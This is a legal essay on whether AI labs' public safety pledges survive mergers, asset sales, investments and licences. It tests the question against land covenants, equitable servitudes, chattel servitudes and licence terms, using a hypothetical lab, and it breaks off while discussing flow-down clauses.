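# Making AI Safety Commitments Survive Acquisitions, Investments and Licensing Deals

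## What AI labs promise, and what happens to a promise when control changes hands

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have publicly promised to test models for dangerous abilities before release, let outsiders examine them, guard them against theft and, in the extreme case, hold a model back. Such a promise, whether made to the public or in a contract, is a safety commitment, or pledge for short. The same companies also merge, take on investors, sell parts of their business and license their technology. Others can even gain control of a model without any change to the company that made it, because anyone with a copy of the model weights, the numbers learned in training, can run the model and change it.

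An acquisition, investment or licensing deal can raise the question of whether an AI lab's safety pledge binds a successor (a person or company that takes over a business or asset from the one that made the pledge), an investor or a licensee. None of them made the pledge, and some may never have heard of it. No court seems to have ruled on this question for an AI safety pledge, so lawyers have to reason from older disputes over land, patents, customer data and company charters. Even if courts settled a rule long ago in one of those fields, applying it to AI is only an inference.

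### The kinds of commitment

The most detailed pledges are in frontier AI frameworks, which developers write and publish to explain how they assess and limit catastrophic risk from their most capable models. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The developer typically names a dangerous ability, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, describes tests that would show a model nearing that ability, and lists the protections it will have in place before it releases a model that reaches it. No other party signs the framework, and although state frontier AI laws now put some duties on developers that publish one, the developer still writes the text and can revise it.

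In a joint pledge, several companies accept the same short text, usually at a government's invitation. The text has to suit all of them, so it tends to be vaguer than a framework.

Developers set use limits in ordinary contracts. A licence or terms of service may forbid a customer to use a model for weapons work or to remove its safeguards. The customer has agreed to these terms, and a court will enforce them as it would any other contract. However, they mostly bind the customer, and the developer promises little.

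Governance promises are about who makes decisions. A company may write a public purpose into its charter, give an outside trust a say in choosing directors, or set up a board committee on safety. These arrangements are meant to stop the people who apply the safety rules from dropping them under commercial pressure, but they don't set rules for any particular model.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI, from American courts' handling of sentencing software to the EU's AI Act, against criteria from political theory. Rost calls the labs' voluntary commitments the "actually operative governance mechanism for the most capable AI systems in existence", but concedes that they have the weakest institutional design of the six. The comparison is one analyst's judgement, as Rost acknowledges, but few people in the field would dispute its assessment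 of the voluntary commitments.

### Duration and successors in the joint pledges

President Joe Biden's administration obtained the first set of joint pledges. Seven companies agreed in July 2023 and eight more (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability) in September, according to the fact sheet that Longterm Wiki reproduces. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, has eight headings. Companies promise to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find flaws (red-teaming) and to share what they learn about risks with governments and each other. They also promise to protect unreleased weights, reward people who report vulnerabilities, make AI-generated audio and images recognisable, and publish reports on what new models can and cannot do. The remaining headings cover research on societal risks and work on problems such as climate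 change and cancer detection.

The companies "intend" their promises to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". That ties the end of the promises to an event outside the companies' control, which is more than most pledges do. But the text doesn't specify whose regulations count or who decides whether the issues are substantially the same. Intending to keep a promise in force is also weaker than committing to do so. The text doesn't mention successors, so it doesn't require a signatory that sells its model business to pass the commitments on.

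The scope of the commitments also matters in a sale. Where a commitment mentions particular models, it covers only those "overall more powerful" than the best model that the company making the pledge has so far produced. Suppose a small lab with a new, covered model merges into a larger company that already has a stronger one. If "the company" now means the larger company, a reading nobody seems to have tested, the new model may drop out of scope on the day of the merger, although nothing about the model has changed.

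The commitments under the security heading have a similar gap. Signatories promise to limit access to unreleased weights to people whose jobs require it, and to store the weights in a way that reduces "the risk of unsanctioned release". As worded, the clause covers theft but doesn't stop the owner from selling the weights, because a sale that the board approves is sanctioned.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul that South Korea and the UK co-hosted. Sixteen companies joined at the outset, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024), and more had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Signatories agreed to publish their own frameworks with thresholds for severe risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all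 if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. That promise is stronger than any in the 2023 text, but the commitments are voluntary, as the law firm Freshfields noted for its clients in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024). They have no end date and no clause on successors, and they expressly allow signatories to change their approach if they explain the change publicly.

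The newest joint pledge dates from 29 September 2026. President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a two-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose text bears the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Super intelligence" is the term Trump has told federal agencies to use for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

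- Each company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment. The monitoring covers cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the company must also ensure that its models do not break into other people's systems.
- An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
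- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The board committee is a governance promise inside a joint pledge, so the categories overlap in practice.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December 2026, after the companies had met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines from a White House statement. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and to "aim" to convene the independent board committee to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

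The accord text quoted in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets no end date and does not mention successors. Its closest passage on duration concerns legislation. The signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and commit themselves "regardless of whether this is required of companies". A new statute would therefore not end this promise, whereas it would have ended the 2023 one. The text is also addressed to companies "training and deploying" frontier models, and a buyer of finished weights may only deploy them. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters at the time that "this is a start", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

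It can even be unclear which company made a promise. Reports of the signing name xAI, but the December deadlines are listed under SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI in February. No pledge changed hands, because SpaceX already owned xAI when Elon Musk signed. But the two lists don't show whether the promise covers only the xAI business or all of SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft both joined the 2023 commitments but are not part of the accord, so a signatory that sold a model to either would be selling to a company with no accord pledge of its own.

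### One invented lab and four deals

Suppose a developer, Lab A, has publicly pledged not to release a model above a stated danger threshold without stated safeguards, to allow outside testing before each release, and to use a fifth of its computing power for safety research. A deal affects these pledges differently because the first is tied to a model, the second to each release, and the third to a budget.

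**Merger or share purchase.** Lab A may merge with another company, B, or B may buy all of A's shares. After a share purchase, A has a new owner but remains the same legal person, with the same contracts and debts. Corporate statutes, including the Delaware law that governs many large American companies, transfer both companies' obligations to the company that survives a merger. These rules are settled, and they make obligations more likely to survive this type of deal than any other.

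Once B controls Lab A, it chooses the directors, who choose the managers. Managers could always revise Lab A's framework, but now they can revise it for B's reasons. Even if B wants to keep Lab A's promises, it might not know what they require. Suppose Lab A pledged a fifth of its computing to safety research. When it had 100 units, that meant 20. If the merged company has 1,000 units, the pledge could mean 200, or still 20 if it covers only the old lab's machines.

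**Asset sale.** B may instead buy chosen property from Lab A, here the weights, without buying the company. The purchase agreement normally lists the obligations that B assumes. The rest generally stay with Lab A, subject to court-made exceptions known as successor liability. Lab A is therefore still bound by the release pledge, even though it may no longer have the model, and B is not. Whether Lab A broke the pledge by selling depends on whether handing weights to one buyer counts as a "release", a word that many pledges leave undefined. If it doesn't, Lab A can keep its pledge while B is free to publish the model. If Lab A then pays out the proceeds and dissolves, nobody remains to answer for the pledges.

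**Investment.** If an investor, C, puts money into Lab A in return for shares, Lab A remains the promisor. C is not bound by the promise, since shareholders do not ordinarily answer for what their company owes. But C can still weaken the pledges by voting for directors who dislike them or bargaining for a veto over the budget. The computing pledge is the most exposed because it costs the most every year. The same rule applies to a stock-market flotation, which brings in many more investors. Duball notes that Anthropic had a prospectus for one by September 2026. People who buy shares in a flotation do not promise that the company will keep to its framework.

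**Licence.** Lab A may keep ownership of the weights and license them to D. D then owes only what the licence requires. If the licence doesn't require outside testing, D can alter the model and release the new version without it, and Lab A can reply that its pledge covered only its own releases. If D sublicenses the weights to E, E has a contract with D but not with Lab A, so Lab A may have no direct claim when E misbehaves. Lawyers call the missing legal tie privity, and some rules require it before a promise can bind a later holder.

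In a variant of this deal, called licence-and-hire, a large company licenses a start-up's technology and hires its key staff without buying the company. The pledges stay with the start-up, but the people who could have carried them out leave.

### Notice and the good-faith purchaser

Outside contract and company law, whether a promise binds a buyer often depends on what the buyer knew. The law recognises three kinds of knowledge, which it calls notice. Actual notice means that the buyer knew. Inquiry notice means that the buyer knew enough to make a sensible person ask questions, and the law then treats the buyer as knowing what the answers would have been. Constructive notice comes from a public record such as a land registry. Once a claim is recorded, the law treats every later buyer as knowing about it, including one who never looked. Some courts treat inquiry notice as a form of constructive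 notice, so the labels vary from case to case.

These rules protect the good-faith purchaser, someone who pays value for property without notice of another person's claim on it. If a landowner promises a neighbour never to build on a field, then sells it at full price to someone who had no way to learn of the promise, the neighbour may well lose the right to stop the building. Both the neighbour and the buyer are innocent, but one of them must lose, and the law often favours the buyer, who paid and could not have known.

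In the Lab A example, B has actual notice if Lab A's lawyers send it the framework during the negotiations. B arguably has inquiry notice if it reads in the press that Lab A is known for its safety policies but never asks to see them. Constructive notice is harder to establish, because no register of AI pledges has the legal force of a land registry.

Some commitments are not public. In August 2026, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the US government was withholding the rulebook for its new voluntary framework with leading developers. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked Trump to publish it. A buyer would have to ask a lab what it had agreed to under the rulebook, and the lab might not be free to answer.

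However, notice of a seller's promise binds a buyer only if some rule of law attaches the promise to the thing sold. A woman who buys a used car, knowing that the seller had promised his brother a lift every Friday, does not have to give him those lifts.

### Three ways for a pledge to fail

People who complain that safety pledges do not survive deals may mean any of three problems, and fixing one can leave the others unsolved.

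**There may be no enforceable obligation.** In common-law countries, a promise normally becomes a contract only if its terms are definite and the promisor gets something in return, though courts sometimes protect people who reasonably relied on a bare promise. A person or body, here called the benefit holder, must also have the right to enforce it. Most public pledges name none. The September accord is a clear case. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball found that the White House had announced no means of enforcing it. Trump listed agencies that could pursue bad actors but left out the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business claims. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concludes that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight.

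A lab can fail to keep such a promise even when no deal is involved. At the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before deployment. By late April 2024, three of them had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute the agreed access, according to a Politico report cited by Computer Weekly. That describes only one month, and access given later would still be useful. But if a government cannot force the company that made a promise to keep it, the government loses no legal right when the company changes owner.

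**A developer may be free to change its pledge.** Unlike a party to an ordinary contract, a developer can usually rewrite its own framework alone, and the Seoul commitments anticipate such changes. Even if the law bound B to all of Lab A's obligations in full, B would also receive Lab A's freedom to revise them. A merger already works this way, so the rule that obligations pass to the surviving company offers less protection than it first appears to.

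**The new holder may have taken control without notice of the promise.** This problem arises only in deals, and it is the one a public record could most directly fix. How often it happens is an empirical question, though anyone can read the large labs' frameworks on their websites.

The order of these faults matters. Suppose B reads Lab A's release pledge in full and then buys the weights. If the pledge was never enforceable, B's knowledge of it gives nobody a claim against B. If Lab A was free to withdraw the pledge, it can do so the day before the sale and deliver the weights without it. B's knowledge matters only if the pledge was enforceable and Lab A could not withdraw it, and even then only if some legal device ties the pledge to the weights or to the business that B has bought.

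## Attaching a safety commitment to a model as a covenant attaches to land

Over several centuries, English and American judges worked out when a promise about land binds later owners who never made it. If courts treated a model the same way, anyone who acquired its weights would also be bound by the developer's safety commitment.

The best argument for this approach is that a model that can help someone build a biological weapon can do so whoever owns it. An asset sale leaves the promises with Lab A, but a burden on the weights would follow the weights through any number of sales, even if no purchase agreement mentioned it. It would also remove a perverse reason to sell. If B is free to release a model that Lab A has promised to hold back, the weights may be worth more to B than to Lab A, and a stricter promise makes the sale more profitable.

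### The conditions for a real covenant

A real covenant is a promise about land that binds later owners at law, so an owner who breaks it can owe damages. In *Running Covenants*, a primer on the American rules, Stoebuck (1977) separates the burden of a covenant (the duty to keep the promise) from its benefit (the right to enforce it). Either can pass to a new owner without the other, and for an AI pledge the harder question is whether the burden passes.

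CALI, a publisher of open legal casebooks, lists six conditions for a covenant to attach to land: writing, intent, notice, horizontal privity, vertical privity, and "touch and concern". Meeting them doesn't make an unenforceable pledge enforceable, so suppose Lab A puts its three pledges into a deed with a charity, T, which can enforce them against Lab A.

Most American courts treat a covenant as an interest in land, so it normally has to be in a signed document. But courts can hold housing developers to promises made only in sales brochures if buyers relied on them. A safety commitment in a lab's blog post is more like one of these brochure promises than a covenant in a deed.

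**Intent.** The original parties must have intended the covenant to bind later owners. Lawyers trace the real covenant to Spencer's Case (1583), an English decision about a tenant's promise to build a wall. The landlord could not enforce the promise against a later tenant because it did not mention "assigns", meaning those who take over the lease. American courts no longer require the word. They look at all the circumstances and often infer intent if the promise is closely connected with the land.

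Judges have used the phrase **"touch and concern"** since Spencer's Case without ever quite defining it. Stoebuck's example of a promise that does not touch and concern land is a tenant's promise to paint the landlord's portrait. The next tenant should not have to paint it, even if the lease plainly says so. A promise can touch and concern land without involving physical contact with it. Under the test Stoebuck favours, a burden does so if it makes the owner's legal interest in that land less valuable. The wording can decide whether a promise qualifies. A promise that a plot will never hold a competing shop qualifies, but an owner's promise never to run a competing shop does not, because it restricts the person and is not tied to particular land.

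**Horizontal privity** is a relationship between the two original parties. In its usual American form, they must have made the promise as part of a transfer of land between them, such as a sale or lease. The ALI Adviser's *A Defense of Horizontal Privity in American Property Law* presents this as the common-law rule, though it acknowledges that nearly every scholar who has written about the rule has attacked it. In 1977 Stoebuck relied on a count of eight states that required some form of horizontal privity and six that seemed not to.

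**Vertical privity** requires the later owner to have taken over the promisor's own legal interest in the land. If the promisor is a freeholder, someone who buys the freehold qualifies, but someone who only rents from the promisor does not.

**Notice.** Under modern recording statutes, a buyer who had no notice of a covenant may escape it even if the other conditions are met.

### Leicester Square and the equitable servitude

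In 1808 a landowner named Tulk sold the garden in the middle of Leicester Square in London and kept several of the houses around it. The buyer, Elms, promised for himself and his successors to maintain the garden "uncovered with any buildings". After several more sales, the garden came to Moxhay. His deed contained no such promise, but he admitted he had known about the 1808 promise. When Moxhay claimed a right to build, Tulk sought an injunction.

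The ordinary English courts would not have helped Tulk, because they did not hold a buyer of freehold land to an earlier owner's promise. But the Court of Chancery applied a separate body of rules, known as equity, and in *Tulk v Moxhay* (1848) Lord Chancellor Cottenham kept the injunction in force without asking Tulk's lawyers to argue. He reasoned that if Moxhay could ignore the promise, nobody could safely sell part of their land, because the next buyer might make the rest worthless. He added that Elms's promise would have lowered the price he paid for the garden, and that it would be deeply unfair if he could resell it the next day for more because the new buyer was free of the promise. It did not matter whether the covenant ran with the land at law, because Moxhay had bought with notice of it.

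The argument about price only partly fits Lab A. Elms paid less for the garden because he made a promise to the seller, whereas Lab A built its own model and received no discount. But its pledge may have helped it attract customers and staff, or put off regulation. If Lab A then sells the weights free of the pledge, it keeps those benefits and also collects the full price. A court would have to accept these less direct benefits in place of the discount Elms received.

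The case gave rise to the equitable servitude, a promise about property that a court will enforce by injunction against a later owner who acquired the property with notice of the promise. It suits safety pledges better than a real covenant does, because an injunction can stop a release, whereas damages come after it. It also requires neither kind of privity. The burden attaches to the land and binds whoever possesses it, including a tenant. In 1906 an English court held that even a squatter who had acquired title by long occupation took the land subject to its restrictions. By analogy, a servitude on model weights could bind a licensee, and perhaps also someone who stole the weights.

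The rule on notice is also fairly favourable to the person enforcing the promise. Stoebuck points out that lack of notice protects only a good-faith purchaser, so someone who received the land as a gift is bound regardless. In a 1925 Michigan case, the uniform appearance of a neighbourhood gave a buyer at least inquiry notice of restrictions. A lab's reputation for safety might likewise give a buyer notice of its commitments.

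Later judges narrowed the rule by adding two requirements, both of which cause problems for AI pledges. The promise had to restrict how the owner uses the land, and it had to benefit other land nearby. Gasztowicz notes that both requirements fit the facts of *Tulk* but were not part of Cottenham's reasoning.

### Promises to refrain and promises to act

English law still distinguishes sharply between negative promises and affirmative ones. Estates Gazette's *Rhone and another v Stephens (Executrix)* reports a 1994 case about a house whose roof also covered part of the cottage next door. When the owner of both sold the cottage in 1960, he promised that he and his successors would keep that part of the roof watertight. Both properties later changed hands, the roof fell into disrepair, and the cottage's new owners sued. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against them.

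Lord Templeman reasoned that someone who buys land subject to a ban on building never acquires the right to build, so enforcing the ban takes nothing away from them. A duty to repair is different because it requires work and money from someone who never agreed to provide either. As an earlier judge had said, "the land cannot spend money on improving itself". The Lords also refused to turn equity into "a rule of notice", under which knowing about a promise would be enough to bind a buyer.

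Whether a covenant is affirmative or restrictive depends more on its substance than its wording. Elms's promise to "keep and maintain" the garden was worded affirmatively, but later judges read it as containing a ban on building, which was the part that bound Moxhay. According to an article in Estates Gazette, Tulk's widow later demanded repairs to the garden under the same covenant, and arguments about the square continued.

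American courts are more willing to enforce affirmative covenants. New York resisted them from 1913 until 1959, when its highest court all but abandoned its rule against them, and Stoebuck found that courts elsewhere enforced both affirmative and negative covenants. Many American homeowners pay dues to an association because of a covenant that came with the house. Even so, a negative promise is easier to enforce, because a judge can forbid a release in one sentence but might have to supervise a promised research programme for years.

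The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Property (Servitudes)* (2000) would remove more of the old barriers. The Institute is a body of judges, lawyers and scholars that publishes influential summaries of American law, and this one replaced a 1944 version. It drops the horizontal privity requirement. Instead of applying the "touch and concern" test, courts would consider directly whether a servitude is illegal, unconstitutional or against public policy. People who own no nearby land could also hold the benefit if they have a legitimate interest in enforcing the servitude. *Optimal Standardization in the Law of Property* (Merrill and Smith, 2000) describes the result as a "contractualized" view, in which courts mainly enforce what the parties intended.

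A Restatement does not bind a court until that court adopts it. Scarpato (2013) calls this one "a plainly normative source", meaning it often describes what the law should be. Elia found that courts have followed such reforms unevenly. This Restatement also deals only with land, so a lawyer arguing about a model could cite it only as a well-considered analogy.

### Testing Lab A's three pledges

If a court treated weights as it treats land, the traditional rules would apply to Lab A's deed with T as follows.

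| Condition | Real covenant | Equitable servitude | Lab A's pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Usually required | Usually required | All three pass |
| Intent to bind successors | Required | Usually inferred | All three pass if the deed says so |
| Touch and concern | Required | Required | Release and testing pass if worded about these weights; computing fails |
| Horizontal privity | Required in many states | Not required | All three fail as real covenants, because T never transferred the weights to Lab A |
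| Vertical privity | Required | Not required | A buyer of the weights meets it; a licensee does not |
| Notice | Often needed under recording statutes | Needed against a buyer who paid | All three pass if the buyer saw the deed |
| Negative promise | Not required in the US | Required in England, but not by most American courts | Release passes; testing passes if reworded; computing fails |

The release pledge does best, provided it is worded to restrict the use of identified weights, as in "No holder of these weights will release them without these safeguards." This wording also makes the weights less valuable to their owner, as Stoebuck's preferred test requires. "Lab A will not release a dangerous model" restricts a company instead, like the owner's promise never to run a shop.

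As written, the testing pledge is affirmative because someone has to arrange and pay for the tests. Lab A could turn it into a ban on releasing the weights until an outside evaluator has tested them. A later owner could then comply by doing nothing, as Moxhay could by leaving the garden alone.

The computing pledge concerns how a company spends its resources, so the next holder of one model has no more reason to perform it than a new tenant has to keep the previous tenant's promise to paint the landlord's portrait. If Lab A owns its data centre, it could try to attach a covenant to that land, but B could buy the weights without the data centre and run them somewhere else.

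### The closed list of property rights

Courts may well refuse to treat model weights like land. Merrill and Smith point out that people can put almost any promise into a contract, but courts enforce only a limited number of recognised forms as property, a principle called the *numerus clausus* (closed number). English courts refused to extend servitudes to goods, and American courts have mostly done the same.

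Merrill and Smith justify the closed list by the extra work that unusual rights create for strangers. Suppose that a hundred people own watches, and one of them sells someone the right to use his watch on Mondays. When he later sells the watch, he gets less for it and bears that loss himself. But anyone buying one of the other ninety-nine watches now has to check for Monday rights too, and the first owner does not compensate them for the trouble. In the same way, if Lab A could attach a pledge of its own design to its weights, people buying other labs' models would have to check for hidden pledges.

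The legal scholar Richard Epstein argues that a public record of the promise is enough to protect buyers. Merrill and Smith reply that people still have to find, read and understand what is on the record, which takes more work when the rights are unusual. Their reply is convincing for watches, but weaker for the most capable AI models, because the weights of such models rarely change hands and a company buying them would already be paying lawyers to examine the deal. The reply is stronger if pledges can attach to any of the many models that anyone can download. A burden on weights would therefore be easier to defend if it applied only to the most capable models and used standard terms.

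The list isn't completely closed. Merrill and Smith acknowledge that *Tulk* itself added to it, and they find the principle weakest in intellectual property, where courts have created several new rights. The legal scholar Christina Mulligan, however, argues that the case for a closed list is even stronger for intellectual property than for land, according to Written Description's *Mulligan Numerus Clausus for IP* (2012). Chang and Smith's *The Numerus Clausus Principle, Property Customs, and the Emergence of New Property* (2015) reports that courts in several countries have allowed custom to create new forms, but AI developers have no settled custom of selling weights subject to a pledge. New forms more often come from legislation. Condominiums, for example, became common in the United States only in the 1960s, after nearly every state had passed a statute allowing them.

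### The cost of checking

Hansmann and Kraakman (2001), in *Property, Contract, and Verifiability*, are more concerned with verification than with unfamiliar forms of property. They compare a new form to a new word, which does not make a language's existing words harder to understand. But if A keeps some right in a thing and sells the rest to B, who sells to C, then C needs a reliable way to find out what A kept. A judge may later need to establish what C had been told. The version they published the following year, *Property, Contract, and Verification* (2002), concludes that the restrictions on property forms exist to help with such checks.

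Hansmann and Kraakman's main example is an artist who wants to stop later owners from altering a painting. She could make the first buyer promise to obtain the same promise from the next buyer, and so on, with a penalty of perhaps half the sale price for breaking the chain. She could also mark the painting in a way the law recognises, or enter her right in a registry. Each method burdens the people who use the right, those who don't use it but have to check for it, and whoever runs the system. Hansmann and Kraakman think the law should support a new property right only if its value outweighs all these burdens combined.

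Their test gives mixed results for model weights. Keeping a dangerous model from the public could be worth a great deal, and few buyers would have to make the check. But a notice attached to a file works poorly, because anyone can copy the weights without it. B could compute a digital fingerprint to confirm that it has the exact file named in a deed, but changing a single number in the file changes the fingerprint. The content of the promise is even harder to check. While B can see whether someone has built on a garden, it cannot easily tell whether its safeguards are as strong as a framework requires, particularly if Lab A has revised that framework several times.

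### Who can enforce the promise

Tulk still owned houses on the square, and a building in the garden would have harmed them. English courts later required a person enforcing such a promise against a later owner to own land that benefits from it. In *London County Council v Allen* (1914), the council had obtained a promise that nobody would build on a plot it wanted for a road, but it could not enforce the promise against a later owner because it owned no land that the promise benefited. American courts have split on whether to require this.

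T is in the same position as the council. It owns nothing that gains value when Lab A's model stays unreleased, and the pledge protects the public at large. Homeowners' associations have won the right to enforce covenants without owning land, but they act for members who do.

Conservationists had the same difficulty, and legislatures solved it. A landowner may want to promise a charity that nobody will ever build on a wetland, although the charity owns no land nearby. The Uniform Conservation Easement Act, a model statute from 1981 that many American states have adopted, allows this if the holder of the benefit is a government body with power to hold interests in land or a charity whose purposes include conservation. The Act overrides the common-law objections, making the easement valid even if the holder has no neighbouring land, there is no privity, the benefit does not touch and concern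 any land, and the landowner has affirmative duties. The landowner can also give a second eligible body the right to enforce the easement. The holder must accept the easement and record its acceptance, so somebody has always agreed to enforce it.

A similar statute for AI could name a government testing institute, or charities with a safety purpose and technical staff, as possible benefit holders. It would also answer the objection about the closed list, since a legislature can add a form that judges would refuse to invent. But it would not make labs sign. American landowners who donate a conservation easement can often claim a tax deduction, and a lab would need some comparable reason to accept a covenant that reduces the value of its model. Enforcement would also be harder, because the holder of an AI covenant would need access to B's computers, whereas a land trust can inspect a wetland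 by walking around it once a year.

### Models that are soon replaced

Leicester Square, which was sold under a covenant in 1808, is still there, but a leading AI model may be out of date within a year. A covenant on that model's weights does not apply to the next model, and most safety pledges, like the White House commitments of 2023, are mainly about future models.

Land law has a partial answer in the radius clause, in which a shopping-centre owner sometimes promises a tenant to allow no competing shop on any land it owns, or later acquires, within a certain distance. Stoebuck saw no reason in principle why the burden should not attach to new land as soon as the owner acquires it, and the few decisions he found supported this view. The practical obstacles are greater. Some states require the deed to describe the burdened land, which is difficult before the land is known. A later buyer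 may also have no notice of the promise, because it is in an older deed to a different plot.

Lab A's deed could likewise cover every future model it trains that exceeds a stated level of ability. Each new model would carry the burden once it existed, and B would take on that burden with any such model it bought. But a radius clause applies to land that the promisor acquires, and B made no promise. A model that B trains itself would therefore be free of the burden, even if B used Lab A's code, data and former staff to train it.

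B might not even need to start from scratch. Moxhay would still have owned the same land if he had dug up the garden, but if B trains Lab A's model further, it may change every number in the file, and T would have to prove that the result was still the model named in the deed. A careful drafter would extend the covenant to anything derived from the weights. B could then train a new model on the old one's answers, a technique called distillation, and argue that the new model contains none of the numbers that Lab A promised to protect.

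## Restrictions that follow copies of a model to new holders

Lab A could look to the law on goods and software instead of the law on land. For more than a century, companies have tried to control what later holders do with medicines, ships, printer cartridges and computer programs, and AI developers already attach conditions to many of the models they release. Judging by this history, a restriction is unlikely to follow the weights automatically. It can bind a licensee and a sublicensee if each agrees to it. Lab A's best claim in the United States against a holder who agreed to nothing is probably for misuse of a trade secret, and it loses that claim if it publishes the weights or sells them outright.

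### Conditions attached to goods

An equitable servitude on a chattel (a movable good) would bind later owners who knew of a promise about it, as the covenant on Leicester Square bound Moxhay. *Contract-Wrapped Property* (D'Onfro, 2024) gives the example of a grower who sells rosebushes to a florist on condition that the florist never sells the roses in the grower's home state. The florist sells some there anyway, to a wedding planner who knows about the condition. The grower can sue the florist for breach of contract. With a servitude, the grower could also get an injunction against the planner, and perhaps against the planner's clients if they knew too.

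American courts have mostly refused to go that far. In *John D. Park & Sons v. Hartman* (1907), a medicine manufacturer sold its products through druggists who had agreed to price controls. A discount reseller that knew about the agreement but had not signed it bought from one of them. A federal appeals court held that the manufacturer could not bind later buyers of its goods to a contract just because they knew about it, though the court accepted that the law allowed this more readily for land.

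Zechariah Chafee, a Harvard law professor, examined this refusal in a 1928 article, "Equitable Servitudes on Chattels". Still only a few decisions openly enforce such a servitude. In one of them, *Nadell & Co. v. Grasso* (1959), a dealer bought damaged containers of Kraft fruit salad and agreed to repackage the contents before selling them. The dealer resold the fruit salad to a second buyer, who put it on the market in the damaged containers. A California court held the second buyer to the agreement because it protected Kraft's reputation. Lab A could make a similar argument if B released a model under Lab A's name without its safeguards. The argument is weaker if B has also bought the name. D'Onfro finds that courts elsewhere have not adopted the approach.

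English judges came closer to a general rule in cases about hired ships. In *De Mattos v Gibson* (1858), Lord Justice Knight Bruce suggested that a person who buys property knowing that the seller has contracted to use it in a particular way may not use it in a way that defeats the contract. In the *Lord Strathcona* case of 1926, the Privy Council, which heard appeals from the British Empire, relied on his remark. It stopped a ship's later owner, who knew that a coal company had hired the ship, from using it in a way inconsistent with the hire.

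In *Port Line, Ltd. v. Ben Line Steamers, Ltd* (Lloyd's Law Reports, 1958), Ben Line had bought a ship with notice that Port Line still had her on hire. When the government requisitioned the ship, Port Line claimed the compensation. Mr Justice Diplock rejected the claim because he thought *Lord Strathcona* was wrong. He added that Ben Line would have won even under the *Lord Strathcona* rule, because it had not actually known what rights the hire contract gave Port Line. On that reasoning, a buyer who knows only that Lab A has a safety framework would not be bound by its terms.

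Even if *Lord Strathcona* is right, it is of limited help. The coal company had its own commercial interest in using that particular ship, whereas T, the charity in Lab A's deed, has no use for the weights. The court also only stopped the new owner from using the ship in ways inconsistent with the old contract. It did not make the owner perform that contract, so a similar order could block a release but could not make B pay for tests.

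In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), the US Supreme Court limited the control that patents give over goods after they are sold. Lexmark sold printer cartridges at a discount to customers who promised to use them once and return them. Impression Products acquired, refilled and resold the empties, and Lexmark sued it for patent infringement. The Court held that a patent owner who sells an item uses up its patent rights in that item, whatever conditions it places on the sale. Lexmark could still sue the customers who broke their promises, but it could not use its patents against Impression. The Court treated licences differently, because a licensor has not given up the item. If courts took the same view of weights, Lab A would keep more control by licensing them than by selling them.

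### Whether the objections apply to powerful models

Software companies found a way around the rule against servitudes on goods. American courts held in the 1990s that a user needs the copyright owner's permission to run a program, because running it makes a temporary copy in the computer's memory. A company could attach conditions to that permission, and anyone who later acquired the program needed permission too.

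Van Houweling, in *The New Servitudes* (2008), used land law to examine these terms. She groups objections to servitudes into three kinds: the difficulty of finding and understanding them, the "problem of the future", and harm to outsiders. The first is a minor objection for Lab A's weights. The second is more serious, because a clause that names a particular test in 2026 may require something useless by 2028, when Lab A may no longer exist to agree to a change. A ban on resale can hurt outsiders who had no say in it. A safety restriction, such as a ban on releasing a dangerous model, is meant to protect them, so it is easier to justify than most of the terms Van Houweling had in mind.

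D'Onfro worries that courts are now enforcing servitudes on ordinary goods without noticing, because lawyers argue the cases purely as contract disputes. Tamko, for example, prints terms on the wrapping of its roofing shingles. The terms are meant to bind later owners of the house, who may never see the wrapping. Courts have repeatedly enforced them, and one federal appeals court reasoned that the roofer had accepted the terms as the homeowner's agent. D'Onfro would prefer courts to reject all such servitudes, mainly because they raise costs for consumers, create waste and stop people repairing or reusing what they own.

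If courts insist on allowing these restrictions, D'Onfro proposes borrowing the safeguards of land law. A restriction on use would bind a buyer who had notice of it, unless it was irrational, unconscionable or an unreasonable restraint on trade. It would not bind a buyer without notice, or anyone who bought unlabelled goods from a scrapyard or second-hand shop. Under these rules, Lab A's release pledge would have a fair chance of binding a company that read it before buying the weights.

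Klerman and Bechtold, in *Personal Property Servitudes Revisited*, defend servitudes on goods outright. They think existing registries and new technology could give later buyers adequate notice. But notice deals with only one of the objections, and D'Onfro's concern about reuse would still apply to a restriction that stopped people adapting a small, harmless model. The law is unsettled, and a lab that relied on a servitude today would be asking a court to do something new.

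### How a licence passes its terms on

A licence avoids this difficulty because each holder agrees to its terms. Suppose Lab A licenses its weights to D and wants the same limits to apply to E, who will get the weights from D. Lab A can include a flow-down clause, which requires D to impose the restrictions on anyone it passes the model to, and requires those recipients to do the same.

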